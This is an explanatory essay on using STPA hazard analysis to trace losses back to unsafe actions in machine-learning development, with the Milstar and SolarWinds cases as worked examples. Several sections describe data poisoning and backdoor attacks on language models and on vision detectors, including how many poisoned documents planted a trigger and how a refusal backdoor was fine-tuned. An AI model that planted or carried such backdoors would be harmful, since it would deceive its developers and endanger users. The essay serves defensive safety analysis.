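# Tracing operational losses back to unsafe control actions in machine-learning development

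## Hazard analysis by control loops, and the delay between training and harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Its premise is that accidents and other losses come from inadequate control, whether or not any part has broken. Engineers first used it for safety and later for security, where the harm may come from a deliberate attack. Machine learning is particularly difficult for security analysts because an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, and the harm may follow months later in a product that the attacker never touched and that did not exist at the time of the attack.

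Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for practitioners, illustrate the premise with a 2012 landing in Moscow. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas argue that no component failed. Older methods of hazard analysis start from component failures and combine their probabilities, so they have little to analyze in a case like this.

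### One control loop

In a car with automatic emergency braking, the braking computer is the *controller*, and its one *control action* is Brake. The *controlled process* is the car's motion along the road. The computer receives *feedback* as wheel speeds and camera images, which it uses to maintain a *process model*, a set of stored values for the car's speed and whatever lies ahead. A control algorithm uses the process model to determine when to brake, for example when the stored values place a pedestrian twenty metres in front of a fast-moving car.

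Leveson and Thomas describe the process model as the controller's beliefs, and they apply the same scheme to people, whose process model is usually called a mental model. For a machine, "belief" means only the stored values. The word is useful because a belief can be false even when every part works. For example, if a car's stored value is "road clear" while a child is crossing, the algorithm will do what its designers specified and the car will not brake.

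Real systems have many such loops, arranged in levels of authority. The driver is above the braking unit and can switch it off, and the manufacturer is above both and can recall the car. In the diagrams, downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback.

### From losses to loss scenarios

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the system's stakeholders name the *losses* they will not accept, such as death, injury, damage, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The analysts then name the *hazards*, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. The tutorial slides *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) give losses and hazards for a car that fit the example. L-1 is loss of life or serious injury, L-2 is damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it, and hazard H-1 is that the vehicle does not maintain a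 safe distance from nearby objects.

The distinction between losses and hazards shows what designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. A hazard also has to describe the whole system. "Brake failure" is one possible cause of H-1, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard will tend to overlook the other causes.

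The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a model of who or what controls each process, through which actions and using what feedback. The model is functional, so an arrow means only that one party can send a command or report to another, through any channel. The recipient may not obey the command, and the report may be false.

In the third step, the analysts examine each control action for conditions that would make it dangerous. An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe. They call the list provably complete, though they allow for sub-cases such as braking too weakly or on one side only. For the braking unit, the four might be as follows.

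| How the control action is unsafe | Example for the braking unit |
|---|---|
| Not providing it leads to a hazard | The unit does not provide Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path [H-1] |
| Providing it leads to a hazard | The unit provides Brake on a clear road while a lorry follows close behind [H-1] |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The unit provides Brake too late for the car to stop short of the pedestrian [H-1] |
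| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The unit stops providing Brake while the car is still closing on the pedestrian [H-1] |

Each unsafe control action (UCA) entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. The context matters most, because an action that was unsafe in every context would never have got into the design. It must state the true condition of the world. "The unit does not brake because it believes the road is clear" is a badly formed UCA because it mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, which analysts identify in the next step. Analysts include an entry even when existing safeguards might prevent the harm. For example, an attentive driver might brake in time, but STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts assume that the driver does not.

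Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller, such as "the unit *must* provide Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path." These constraints make up much of the method's practical output.

The fourth step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which describe the causal factors that can lead to unsafe control actions and to hazards. Leveson and Thomas divide these scenarios into two classes.

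The first class covers the reasons a controller would produce a UCA. The controller may fail physically, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. Their example is an aircraft's automatic brake. During a landing, the anti-skid function can make the measured wheel speed drop to zero for a moment. The brake controller misinterprets this correct reading as meaning that the aircraft has stopped, so it does not brake.

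In the second class, the controller issues the right command, but a hazard arises because the command is not carried out properly. The fault may lie on the path from the controller to the process, as when a wiring error keeps the Brake command from reaching the actuator. It may also lie in the process itself, as when the brakes engage but the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway.

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts include underlying causes in their scenarios. In one draft scenario, an aircraft's brake controller wrongly registers that the plane is still in the air because no touchdown signal arrived. They mark the draft as incomplete, with a "Why?", until it lists reasons for the missing signal: hydroplaning wheels, a filter that delays the speed reading, or failed switches. Without these reasons, a designer doesn't know what to prevent. The finished scenario refers to its unsafe control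 action, which refers to its hazard, which refers to its losses, so a reader can trace the links in either direction.

### Adding an adversary

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. They argued that safety and security professionals share the task of preventing losses, and that security analysis had focused too much on threats as the immediate cause. STPA-Sec examines the wider structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state, which a threat then exploits. Security specialists are meant to do the analysis with operations staff and domain experts.

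The procedure hardly changes, because analysts use the same kinds of losses and hazards, the same control structure and the same four types of UCA, and consider an adversary only in step four, when they look for causes. Leveson and Thomas add four questions at that step: whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, whether one could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback, whether one could do the same to the control action, and whether one could interfere with the controlled process directly. For the aircraft, their answers include a spoofed wheel speed, a flood of traffic that blocks the Brake command, and an injected command that puts the brakes into another mode.

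All three of those answers describe someone who interferes with a working aircraft. The question about the control algorithm is different because an adversary could have introduced the flaw years before the landing. It is also the only one of the four questions for which Leveson and Thomas give no example. So STPA-Sec can cover sabotage during development, but it provides almost no detail on it, and machine learning requires a good deal more.

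Hazard analysis that does not start from the attacker's motives suits this kind of sabotage. A batch of mislabeled training images may come from a saboteur or a careless contractor, and it may be impossible to tell which, but the car fails to brake either way. The drawback is that a worst-case method does not estimate how likely an attack is.

### How a model is made, and how an attacker can corrupt it

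A machine-learning system passes through a sequence of stages called the pipeline. A team first collects data, such as labelled photographs or text from the public web. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Developers of large language models usually train in two rounds: pretraining on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, which outside contractors often supply. Evaluators test the result, someone approves its release, and the model goes into a product, where it processes inputs that were not available during training. Developers may then gather data from use and retrain the model, which starts the sequence again. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) groups these stages into two, training and deployment.

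In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters some of the examples a model learns from. The attacker needs no access to the finished model or to the product that contains it.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

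Experiments by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities indicate how few documents an attacker has to get past the people who select training data. The team trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that began normally, then contained a trigger string, then turned to gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. One hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

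Gibberish is a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models. In a second set of experiments, they fine-tuned an existing chat model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. There too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. These findings have two limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with current commercial models, and in a variant where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Some of these flaws may therefore fade before anyone encounters them, but an analyst working from the worst case cannot assume that they will.

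NIST notes that, for models that classify or predict, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs in use. An attacker must first plant the behaviour and then trigger it, and can choose how long to wait in between.

### The missing arrow

Suppose that the car's braking unit relies on a detector, a model trained to label the objects in each camera image, and that the detector has a backdoor. It labels a pedestrian as background if their jacket has a certain printed pattern.

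An analyst can trace part of the cause using a diagram of the car in use. The UCA is the first one in the table, in which the unit does not provide Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path. The scenario belongs to the first class, with a wrong process model as the cause. The camera delivered a correct image, the detector mislabelled it, and the stored value became "road clear". The analyst next needs to record why the detector mislabelled the image, which the diagram does not show.

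A car may fail to brake because a data engineer accepted a flawed batch of street photographs a year earlier. The engineer is also a controller. The control action is to accept or reject a batch, the controlled process is the growing training set, and the feedback comes from quality checks. The engineer's process model was the false belief that the batch was clean. This loop finished before the car's loop began. By the time the car fails to brake, the engineer may have changed jobs and the supplier of the photographs may have closed. If the company retrains often, the engineer may still work there, but on the next detector rather than the one in the car.

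An engineer who admits bad data and the system that later behaves unsafely, such as a car, may never be active at the same time. An arrow in a control structure represents a command or report that one party can send to another while both are active. The engineer sends the car no commands, and the car sends back either no feedback or feedback that arrives too late to matter. Only a file of weights passes from the engineer to the car. A diagram of the system in use can therefore be completely correct and still have no arrow leading back to the cause.

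The underlying theory does not limit the control diagram to operation. Leveson and Thomas give an example of a regulated industry with separate control structures for development and operations, side by side. Most published analyses of machine-learning systems still cover only operation. In a recent example from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) set a team of defenders against a team of attackers over a swarm of surveillance drones. Their slides list poisoned training data among the new ways to attack such systems, but their control diagram shows a human operator, a software agent, a flight control system, sensors and a vision model, and nobody who collects data or trains anything. The attackers' named ideas include disguises, radio jamming, prompt injection and printed patches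 to confuse the vision model, but not tampering with its training data. That is a fair choice for a team playing outsiders with incomplete knowledge of the system. The defenders considered retraining the vision model on doctored images to counter the patches, so their analysis included training as a way to repair the system but not as a point where someone could damage it.

A controller missing from the diagram also gets no safety constraints, because STPA analysts derive constraints by inverting the unsafe actions of the controllers shown there. Defenders who work from a diagram of the drones in flight can require a second sensor or a human check on the vision model's output, and either might help. But they will derive no requirement for the person who accepts the training images, because that person is not in the diagram.

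## Two past cases in which a development flaw caused losses later

Flaws that enter a system during development and cause harm later are older than machine learning. The loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999 began with a typing error, and the SolarWinds breach of 2019 to 2020 began with an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service. Both losses are easier to trace than one caused by a poisoned model, because investigators found the exact number at fault in the Milstar case and the exact file in the SolarWinds case.

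### The Milstar launch of 1999

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV rocket took off from Cape Canaveral carrying a Centaur upper stage and a Milstar military communications satellite. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. The Centaur had to fire its engines three times to reach an orbit 22,300 miles up. Instead, it tumbled and released the satellite into a useless orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles up. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) worked back through the accident board's report one controller at a time.

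The Centaur's navigation unit ran Honeywell's measurement software, which reported the vehicle's motion, and Lockheed Martin's flight control software, which used those reports to steer. The measurement software contained a filter that kept the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. One constant in that filter should have been −1.992476, but the load tape, which carries mission-specific values into the navigation unit, had −0.1992476. With the wrong constant, the filter reduced the roll readings to zero or nearly zero, so the flight control software's process model showed the vehicle as steady while it was rolling. Leveson stresses that neither program failed, since both operated correctly on the instructions and data they had.

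The filter was also unnecessary. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for it early in the design of the first Milstar, then found that it wasn't needed and told Lockheed Martin, which kept it for "consistency".

On 23 December 1997 the control dynamics engineers, who designed the constants, sent the flight software group a memo that printed the correct values and gave the location of an electronic copy. In early February 1999 a flight software engineer began merging more than 700 constants from many sources into one database. The electronic copy was no longer at the location given in the memo, so the engineer started from another file, typed in five filter values by hand, and got one exponent wrong. The engineer believed the entry was correct, and the supervisor, the obvious source of feedback, did not check the typed values.

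The control dynamics engineer who had designed the constants then compared a printout of the tape's values with the memo. The two documents used different number formats, and he signed without noticing the error. Leveson suggests that he may have taken less care because he misunderstood the process, not knowing that someone had typed the values by hand or that no simulation or independent test would use them. After he signed, no one formally checked the tape against the design.

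Other groups did check or test something, but never the tape's own values in a simulation.

| Group | What it checked | What it believed |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin quality assurance | Whether the sign-off report had all its signatures | Producing constants was low-risk, since it had caused no trouble before |
| Lockheed Martin system test laboratory | The flight software, with simulated filter data built from the correct design values | The laboratory could not run the tape's filter values |
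| Analex, Denver office (independent verification) | The flight software with default constants, and the format of the tape's constants | Its simulation could not exercise the filter properly, and the constants it received matched the validated design |
| Analex, Cleveland office | The autopilot design, from a report that gave the correct value | The constants in the design report were the ones that would fly |

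Honeywell tested its own software without the tape. Leveson writes that "nobody tested the load tape, and everyone thought someone else was doing it." Mistaken beliefs about what the simulators could do were particularly harmful. The Lockheed Martin laboratory had been able to run real filter values since it was built, but that knowledge was lost in a series of company mergers. After the accident, engineers established that a run with the real values at either that laboratory or Analex's Denver office would have exposed the error.

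The Air Force programme office might have noticed the gap, but it had essentially nobody assigned to monitor how Lockheed Martin produced and verified the software. The office regarded the software as mature and stable, and since 1994 it had cut its outside monitoring support by more than half.

The tape was loaded into the navigation unit on 14 April. About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin engineers at the Cape saw roll readings much lower than they expected and could not explain them. On Friday 23 April, a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the control dynamics lead in Denver and emailed her own supervisor, who was on holiday. When the supervisor returned the following week, he and the lead discussed the readings and attributed them to the new tape, which had changed the filter values. The tape was the cause, but they mistakenly assumed the change was intended. No one in Denver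 asked for a printout of the readings or talked to the guidance engineer.

On launch day an engineer with the Air Force launch squadron also noticed the low readings and ran a check on the gyroscopes. The checking program used default constants instead of those on the tape, so the check showed no problem. Apparently the ground crew did not know about the defaults. A second squadron engineer saw the data as the service tower rolled back, but he had no procedure for reviewing it and no reference to compare it with.

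In flight, the Centaur rolled back and forth during the first burn. Its thrusters then used almost 85 per cent of their propellant firing to steady it. It lost control again in the second burn and tumbled through the third.

### The SolarWinds compromise of 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds makes Orion, a suite of programs that administrators use to monitor and manage networks. Administrators commonly give Orion very broad privileges. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of code that gives an outsider remote access to a computer.

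The date of entry is uncertain. Krebs on Security (2021) reported the company's first estimate, 4 September 2019. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a date as early as January 2019, citing the company's chief executive. In either case, the people responsible for the company's network did not know that anyone was inside it and had no alarm to alert them.

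The intruders first tested whether they could insert code into Orion. According to SolarWinds, the October 2019 version appears to contain changes made only for this test. The developers released that version believing it was entirely their own work. The intruders could then see that the tampered release had reached customers without objection, so they had better feedback on the company's release process than the company did.

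The working backdoor went into releases from 20 February 2020. The intruders tampered with the automated build environment, which turns the developers' source code into the finished product. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, found that the intruders had designed their tool so that tampered builds would give the developers no errors or warnings. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. In June the intruders removed their code from the build environment, before anyone at SolarWinds had noticed it.

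According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the intruders added their file before SolarWinds digitally signed the updates with its legitimate certificate, so the signature was valid. A valid signature shows that a file comes from the holder of the signing key and has not changed since signing, which was true of these updates. Customers inferred that the contents were safe, but they had no feedback about anything that had happened before signing.

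After installation, the malicious file lay dormant for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the customer's system and, in some cases, contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders decided which customers to pursue. GAO cites SolarWinds' estimates that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. The victims included nine federal agencies. The main purpose was espionage, though GAO notes that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

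A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020, about nine months after the backdoor first went into a build. The security company FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December (iTnews, *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, 2021). The next day CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected devices.

### Accident and attack compared

In both cases, a check compared a flawed item with a reference that had the same flaw. Analex's Denver office compared the tape's constants bit by bit with tables that already contained the wrong value, and they matched. A customer's computer that verified an Orion signature confirmed that the file was the one SolarWinds had signed. Such checks can detect damage that occurs after the reference is created, but not a flaw already in it.

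Whether a flaw was deliberate affects which other checks would have worked. A mistyped constant has the same effect in every run, so requiring testers to simulate the tape as flown would probably have saved the satellite. Requiring tests of the exact Orion release that customers would install might have found nothing, because a short test would have ended within the two weeks when the malware was dormant. CISA also relays FireEye's finding that the malware checked for signs of an analyst's test environment and stopped running if it found them. Because the tampering took place during the build, a better safeguard might have been to rebuild the product on a separate, clean machine and compare the two results.

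The cases also differ in what people could have noticed in time. At Cape Canaveral, several engineers saw the symptom, and one reported it within the company a week before launch. She had no established channel to someone who would have to investigate, so her warning went by voicemail and email to people who had a ready explanation for the symptom. At SolarWinds, the intruders had suppressed the warnings that the developers' own tools might have produced. Even so, SC Media reported that two customer support inquiries appear, in hindsight, to have been related to the attack. A launch team with good readings mostly needs a way to get them to the right expert, while a software company facing an intruder also needs some readings that the intruder cannot alter.

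The Centaur's error affected one rocket, and the loss revealed it within hours. The Orion flaw reached thousands of customers, but fewer than one in a hundred of them are known to have been compromised. Most organizations with the flaw therefore saw no harm that might have prompted them to look for it. Correcting the source would not have been enough either, since the copies that customers had already installed remained after the intruders removed their code from the build environment in June.

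Evidence can also be lost during long delays. The constants file disappeared from its listed location in little over a year, so someone had to type the values. After the SolarWinds attack, agencies told GAO that they could collect only limited evidence because data had been preserved unevenly. CISA advised owners who rebuilt their Orion systems to keep logs for at least 180 days. Keeping them for only 180 days would have been too short for this attack, because even a customer that installed a tampered update in early June would have lost the record of it before CISA's order in mid-December.

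### Where a trained model differs

Each investigation ended with a small flaw that an engineer could compare with a correct version. The Centaur's flaw was a number that was off by a factor of ten, and Orion's was code inserted into a source file.

The load tape is the closer analogy to a trained model, because a model's weights are also numbers that determine how working software behaves. But someone had chosen every constant on the tape, and a memo gave the intended value. A model's weights, which number in the billions for a large language model, are set by the training algorithm, and no document lists what they should be. In a backdoored model, the algorithm has worked as designed on bad examples. An engineer who reads through the weights will not find inserted code or a value that is identifiably wrong, as −0.1992476 was.

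Retraining a machine-learning model to check for tampering is also less helpful. Two untampered training runs on the same data usually produce different weights because training normally starts from random values, so a mismatch between two weight files is not evidence of tampering. Engineers can compare how the two models behave, but they may miss a backdoor unless their tests happen to include its trigger.

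The training data may be easier to read than the weights. A person who opened one of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted would notice the gibberish, although a few hundred such documents are very hard to find in a pretraining collection. An investigator will not be able to tell from the weights of the car's detector which photographs trained it to ignore the patterned jacket. To find out, the investigator needs the batch that the data engineer accepted, if the company still has it.

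## Joining the control structures of development and operation

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's general account of why accidents happen. The practice of drawing development beside operation comes from STAMP. Her diagram in *Engineering a Safer World* shows a regulated American industry such as air transport, with one column for development and one for operation. Both columns run from the legislature down through regulators and company management. The development column ends with the people who design, test and manufacture the product, and the operation column ends with a control loop like the car's, in which human and automated controllers act on a physical process.

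Arrows also run between the development and operations columns. The developers send operating procedures and their assumptions about how customers will use the product. A maintenance group later sends revised procedures, software revisions and replacement hardware. The operations side sends back problem reports, incidents, change requests and performance audits. Leveson left out some of these interactions to keep the diagram readable. She pairs the columns because an aircraft manufacturer may control only development, while safety in flight depends on both the aircraft's design and how the airline operates it.

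### Delays, and parts that change at different speeds

Leveson warns that commands and feedback can arrive late anywhere in such a structure. A safety standard can take years to write and may be out of date when it appears. She also describes *asynchronous evolution*, in which parts of a system change at different speeds until they no longer fit together. In 1994, for example, two US Air Force F-15s accidentally shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The F-15 pilots had instructions to switch to the older radio mode for certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not one of them.

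Machine-learning products are prone to the same problem. A fleet of cars may run the seventh version of a detector while its developers work on the ninth with a new photograph supplier and a new data engineer. An analyst who draws today's development structure will draw the wrong one, because different people and checks produced the detector now on the road.

Leveson gives two common responses to delay. One is to move responsibility down to a level that gets information sooner. In the car, that could mean letting the driver or the braking unit respond to a suspect detector without waiting for the developer. The other is *feedforward control*, acting in advance because the feedback will come too late. A release manager who expects no reports from the road for months can decide before release where and at what speeds the detector may operate.

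Leveson's example of a public water supply shows why operators may want both fast and slow feedback. Measuring the chlorine left in the water gives a quick indication of contamination, and laboratory samples give a more accurate one later. Similarly, running a detector on a test set gives results within hours. Reports from the road take much longer but cover situations that nobody thought to put in the test set, possibly including a pedestrian in a patterned jacket.

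### What published analyses have modelled

Few analysts of machine-learning systems have modelled both development and operation. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with terms for machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems. They found 144 papers and kept 31. They classified 29 of these as modelling only the operating process and two as modelling development as well.

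The count is only a rough guide. Qi and colleagues meant to keep only papers that combined STPA with learning, but the 31 include one on an automatic crane trolley, so some of the 29 that did not model development may have had little training to model. Only five of the 31 dealt with security as well as safety, and these included both papers that modelled development. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that analysts are more likely to look at development when they are considering attackers.

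Two papers on autonomous vehicles offer little help in modelling how a detector gets its training data. In *Integrating Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA Method*, Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018) used STPA for the safety analysis and a framework called the Six-Step Model to keep safety and security work aligned over the vehicle's whole lifecycle. *A Six-Step Model for Safety and Security Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists the framework's six categories: functions, structure, failures, safety countermeasures, cyber-attacks and security countermeasures. Matrices record how entries in one category depend on entries in another, so an analyst can look up which functions an attack would affect, but none of the categories covers the people who build the system.

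The other paper, by Kaneko, Yoshioka and Sasaki, extended STAMP into a scheme called STAMP S&S. A companion paper, *A five-layer model for the analysis of complex socio-technical systems* (Kaneko and Yoshioka, 2020), divides the control structure into society, stakeholders, services, systems and software, and ties the analysis to the stages of the software lifecycle. Data and AI appear together in the software layer, alongside ordinary programs. The companion paper has no worked example. It also treats the arrows as connections in general rather than as control, which makes it harder to say whose action was unsafe.

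Analyses from 2025 and 2026 still tend to begin at release. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, excludes pre-deployment activities from his study of an AI agent that might leak its developer's secrets. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, draw different control systems for the same AI in different phases of its life but analyze only the operating phase. Their table of causes has a column for the phase, and the sample entries are marked operational. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, gave examples of unsafe control actions in an AI decision-support system, such as outputs that bypass validation, and all of them arose in use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets constraints for one hazard on "the deployed AI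 model", requiring that safeguards match its actual capabilities, but much of the work of measuring those capabilities normally happens before release.

There are exceptions. Barrett and colleagues cite Ayvali (2025) as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. Crombie (2025) put the designers, input data, training, evaluation and use of a language-processing tool into one control structure and identified 13 smaller structures inside it. One label in his diagram, "Remove bad inputs", is close to what the car company's data engineer failed to do.

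### The model changes its role at release

Most parts of a control structure keep their roles. A car's brakes are a controlled process throughout the car's life, and the braking unit is a controller. A trained model changes roles. During development it is a controlled process, which engineers steer by choosing data and settings, with test scores as feedback. After release, the weights normally stay fixed in their final state from training, and the model becomes part of a controller that affects what the car does.

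The system's design determines which part of the operational control structure a trained network becomes. Qi and colleagues analyzed a braking system in which a trained network chooses when to brake, so the network's weights are the control algorithm. Earlier control actions, such as choosing the training settings, produced that algorithm. The detector in the running example only labels images. Engineers wrote the car's braking rule by hand, and the detector's weights determine how the braking unit turns images into its process model. An analyst would therefore record a flawed control algorithm in Qi and colleagues' system and a wrong process model in the running example, but would have to look for the origin of both in development.

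Barrett and colleagues describe AI systems as having a "dual-role", as controller and as controlled process, and a system can have both roles at once. A driver who can switch off the braking unit is controlling it while it controls the brakes. The model can therefore still be controlled after release, but its developers can no longer change the weights in the car directly and have to get a new file installed.

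This change of role also helps determine whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, a question for which Leveson and Thomas give no example. For a trained model, an analyst can answer it by examining the loops that set the weights. At each control action in those loops, such as accepting a batch or approving a release, an attacker might try to lead an honest employee into a bad decision.

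### What crosses the boundary, and what should come back

An *artefact* is something made in one phase and used in a later one. A car company might have to keep track of at least these:

| Artefact | Who settles its contents | How people or machines use it later |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Data engineer | Training runs learn from it, so one bad batch can affect several models |
| Model weights | Training engineer, through the training algorithm | The braking unit uses them to interpret camera images |
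| Configuration | Integration engineer | It sets, for example, how certain the detector must be before the unit treats an object as a pedestrian |
| Test report | Evaluators | The release manager and the car maker base their beliefs about the detector on it |
| Operating assumptions | Designers | The car maker uses them to limit where and when the system may run |

A dataset version belongs in the table, though it seldom goes into the car, because it passes from data collection to training, which are also separate phases with different people in charge. The last two rows are documents, which can do harm without containing any code. A test report on the wrong version of the weights would give the release manager a false process model, much as the design report misled Analex's Cleveland office about the constants that would fly on the Centaur.

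Leveson's problem reports and audits are a good start for feedback from operation to development, but a trained model requires more specific reports. The data engineer needs the images that the detector mislabelled and the version of the weights that mislabelled them. The release manager needs reports of near misses and driver interventions, and a list of which version each car runs, since a recall order is useless without that list. The designers need to hear when conditions of use change, for example when the car maker starts selling in a country with different road signs.

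If the developers retrain on images from the road, those images are both feedback on the old detector and training data for the new one. Anyone who can stage a scene in front of the cars, or tamper with the images on their way back to the developers, may be able to poison the new detector. An analyst who draws the channel carrying these images only as feedback will miss that possibility.

### One combined diagram: DeepSTPA

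Perhaps the most obvious way to join the two structures is to draw them as one, as Crombie did. Qi and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, DeepSTPA, to address two gaps they saw in their survey: the papers neglected development, and all 31 treated a model as a single block. They wanted to locate causes inside particular layers of a neural network, each of which transforms the output of the one before.

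DeepSTPA extends the usual operating loop along two axes. The horizontal axis follows the lifecycle through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The vertical axis adds detail, showing the developers' activities in each stage and the individual layers of the deployed model. Dashed lines show feedback, and solid lines show control actions. Qi and colleagues count messages and data as control actions, so a solid line can represent either an order or the handover of a file.

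Qi and colleagues published a case study of an automatic emergency braking system based on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error. The network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the system generally takes the action with the highest estimate. This training uses no labelled photographs, so Qi and colleagues replaced data preparation with "environment preparation", in which a developer designs the simulated scenarios and the reward function. The reward function scores the network's behaviour and penalizes collisions.

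For comparison, they used other researchers' STPA of emergency braking, which covered only the sensors, controller and actuators. An analyst can derive one of their unsafe control actions from that loop, UCA-3, in which the braking component does not provide the correct action signal. The lifecycle axis adds UCA-1, an incomplete reward function, and UCA-2, wrong settings for the training run, neither of which could be derived from a diagram of the car alone. For example, a developer might forget to reward a secondary goal, and the trained network might then send the wrong signal to the brakes.

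The layer axis adds UCA-4 and UCA-5, which are less convincing. In UCA-4, one layer examines its input too coarsely and extracts too little information. But a developer chose how coarse the layer would be, so this is another development action, even though it is drawn inside the car. In UCA-5, the network's estimate of an action's value differs from the true value. Leveson and Thomas would list this error in step four as a cause of an unsafe action, not as an unsafe action itself. The layer axis seems to add little to tracing poisoned data, because an engineer accepted the data before any layer learned from it.

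Blue arrows run backwards through the diagram, so analysts who find a hazard in a deployed component can trace it through evaluation and training to UCA-1 or UCA-2. A diagram of the system in use lacks this link, which is the best argument for a combined drawing. Qi and colleagues go too far when they describe the lifecycle stages as forming a control loop. A working loop needs reports from the road to reach developers, and an analyst can trace an arrow back to a developer who never receives any. The arrows as described also carry no dates or version numbers, so if a company has retrained its network nine times, they don't show which reward function shaped the network in a given car.

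The case also involves no attacker. Qi and colleagues propose remedies for UCA-5 that include more varied training data and extra reward signals, which are ordinary ways to train a better network. None of the remedies limits who may change the reward function.

They then rated DeepSTPA against STPA on six attributes, adapted from the earlier braking study:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
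| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Kinds of causal factor | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Lifecycle phase | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity or difficulty | Low | High |

These are the authors' own judgments, not based on a count of hazards or a record of hours. They call the better coverage unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. Any larger diagram would have the same advantage, including an ordinary STPA with a development column. The entry "Operation" for STPA describes the one analysis they used as a baseline, not the limits of the method. The two ratings of "High" are easier to believe because they count against the authors' proposal.

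### Separate structures joined at artefacts

Drawing a combined diagram also requires somebody who can see the whole system. The photographs may come from one company, the detector from another and the car from a third, and each may refuse to show the others how it works. Leveson allows analysts to analyse part of a large control structure on its own and treat the rest as its inputs or environment, provided they first identify the hazards for the whole system. An analyst can therefore draw development and operation separately and connect them only where an artefact passes between them.

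A small notation is enough. Write a control loop as $(c, a, p, f)$, in which controller $c$ applies control action $a$ to process $p$ and receives feedback $f$. The development structure and the operating structure are then two sets of loops. No control action runs directly from a loop in one set to a loop in the other. They are connected by *joins*, of the form

$$(p,\ t) \xrightarrow{\ x\ } (c',\ k,\ t')$$

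This means that at time $t$ someone fixes the state of process $p$ as artefact $x$, and that from a later time $t'$ controller $c'$ uses $x$ in role $k$. The role may be the controller's algorithm, its process model, its rule for interpreting feedback, or the data it works from. A return channel has a similar form:

$$(p',\ u) \xrightarrow{\ y\ } (c,\ u')$$

A report $y$ leaves the operating process $p'$ at time $u$ and reaches the development controller $c$ at time $u'$. If there is no such report, the analyst writes "none" to record the gap.

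The car needs two joins, because data collection and training are themselves separate phases:

1. (training set, $t_1$) → *dataset version 4* → (training algorithm, data it works from, $t_2$)
2. (weights, $t_3$) → *weights version 7* → (braking unit, rule for interpreting feedback, $t_4$)

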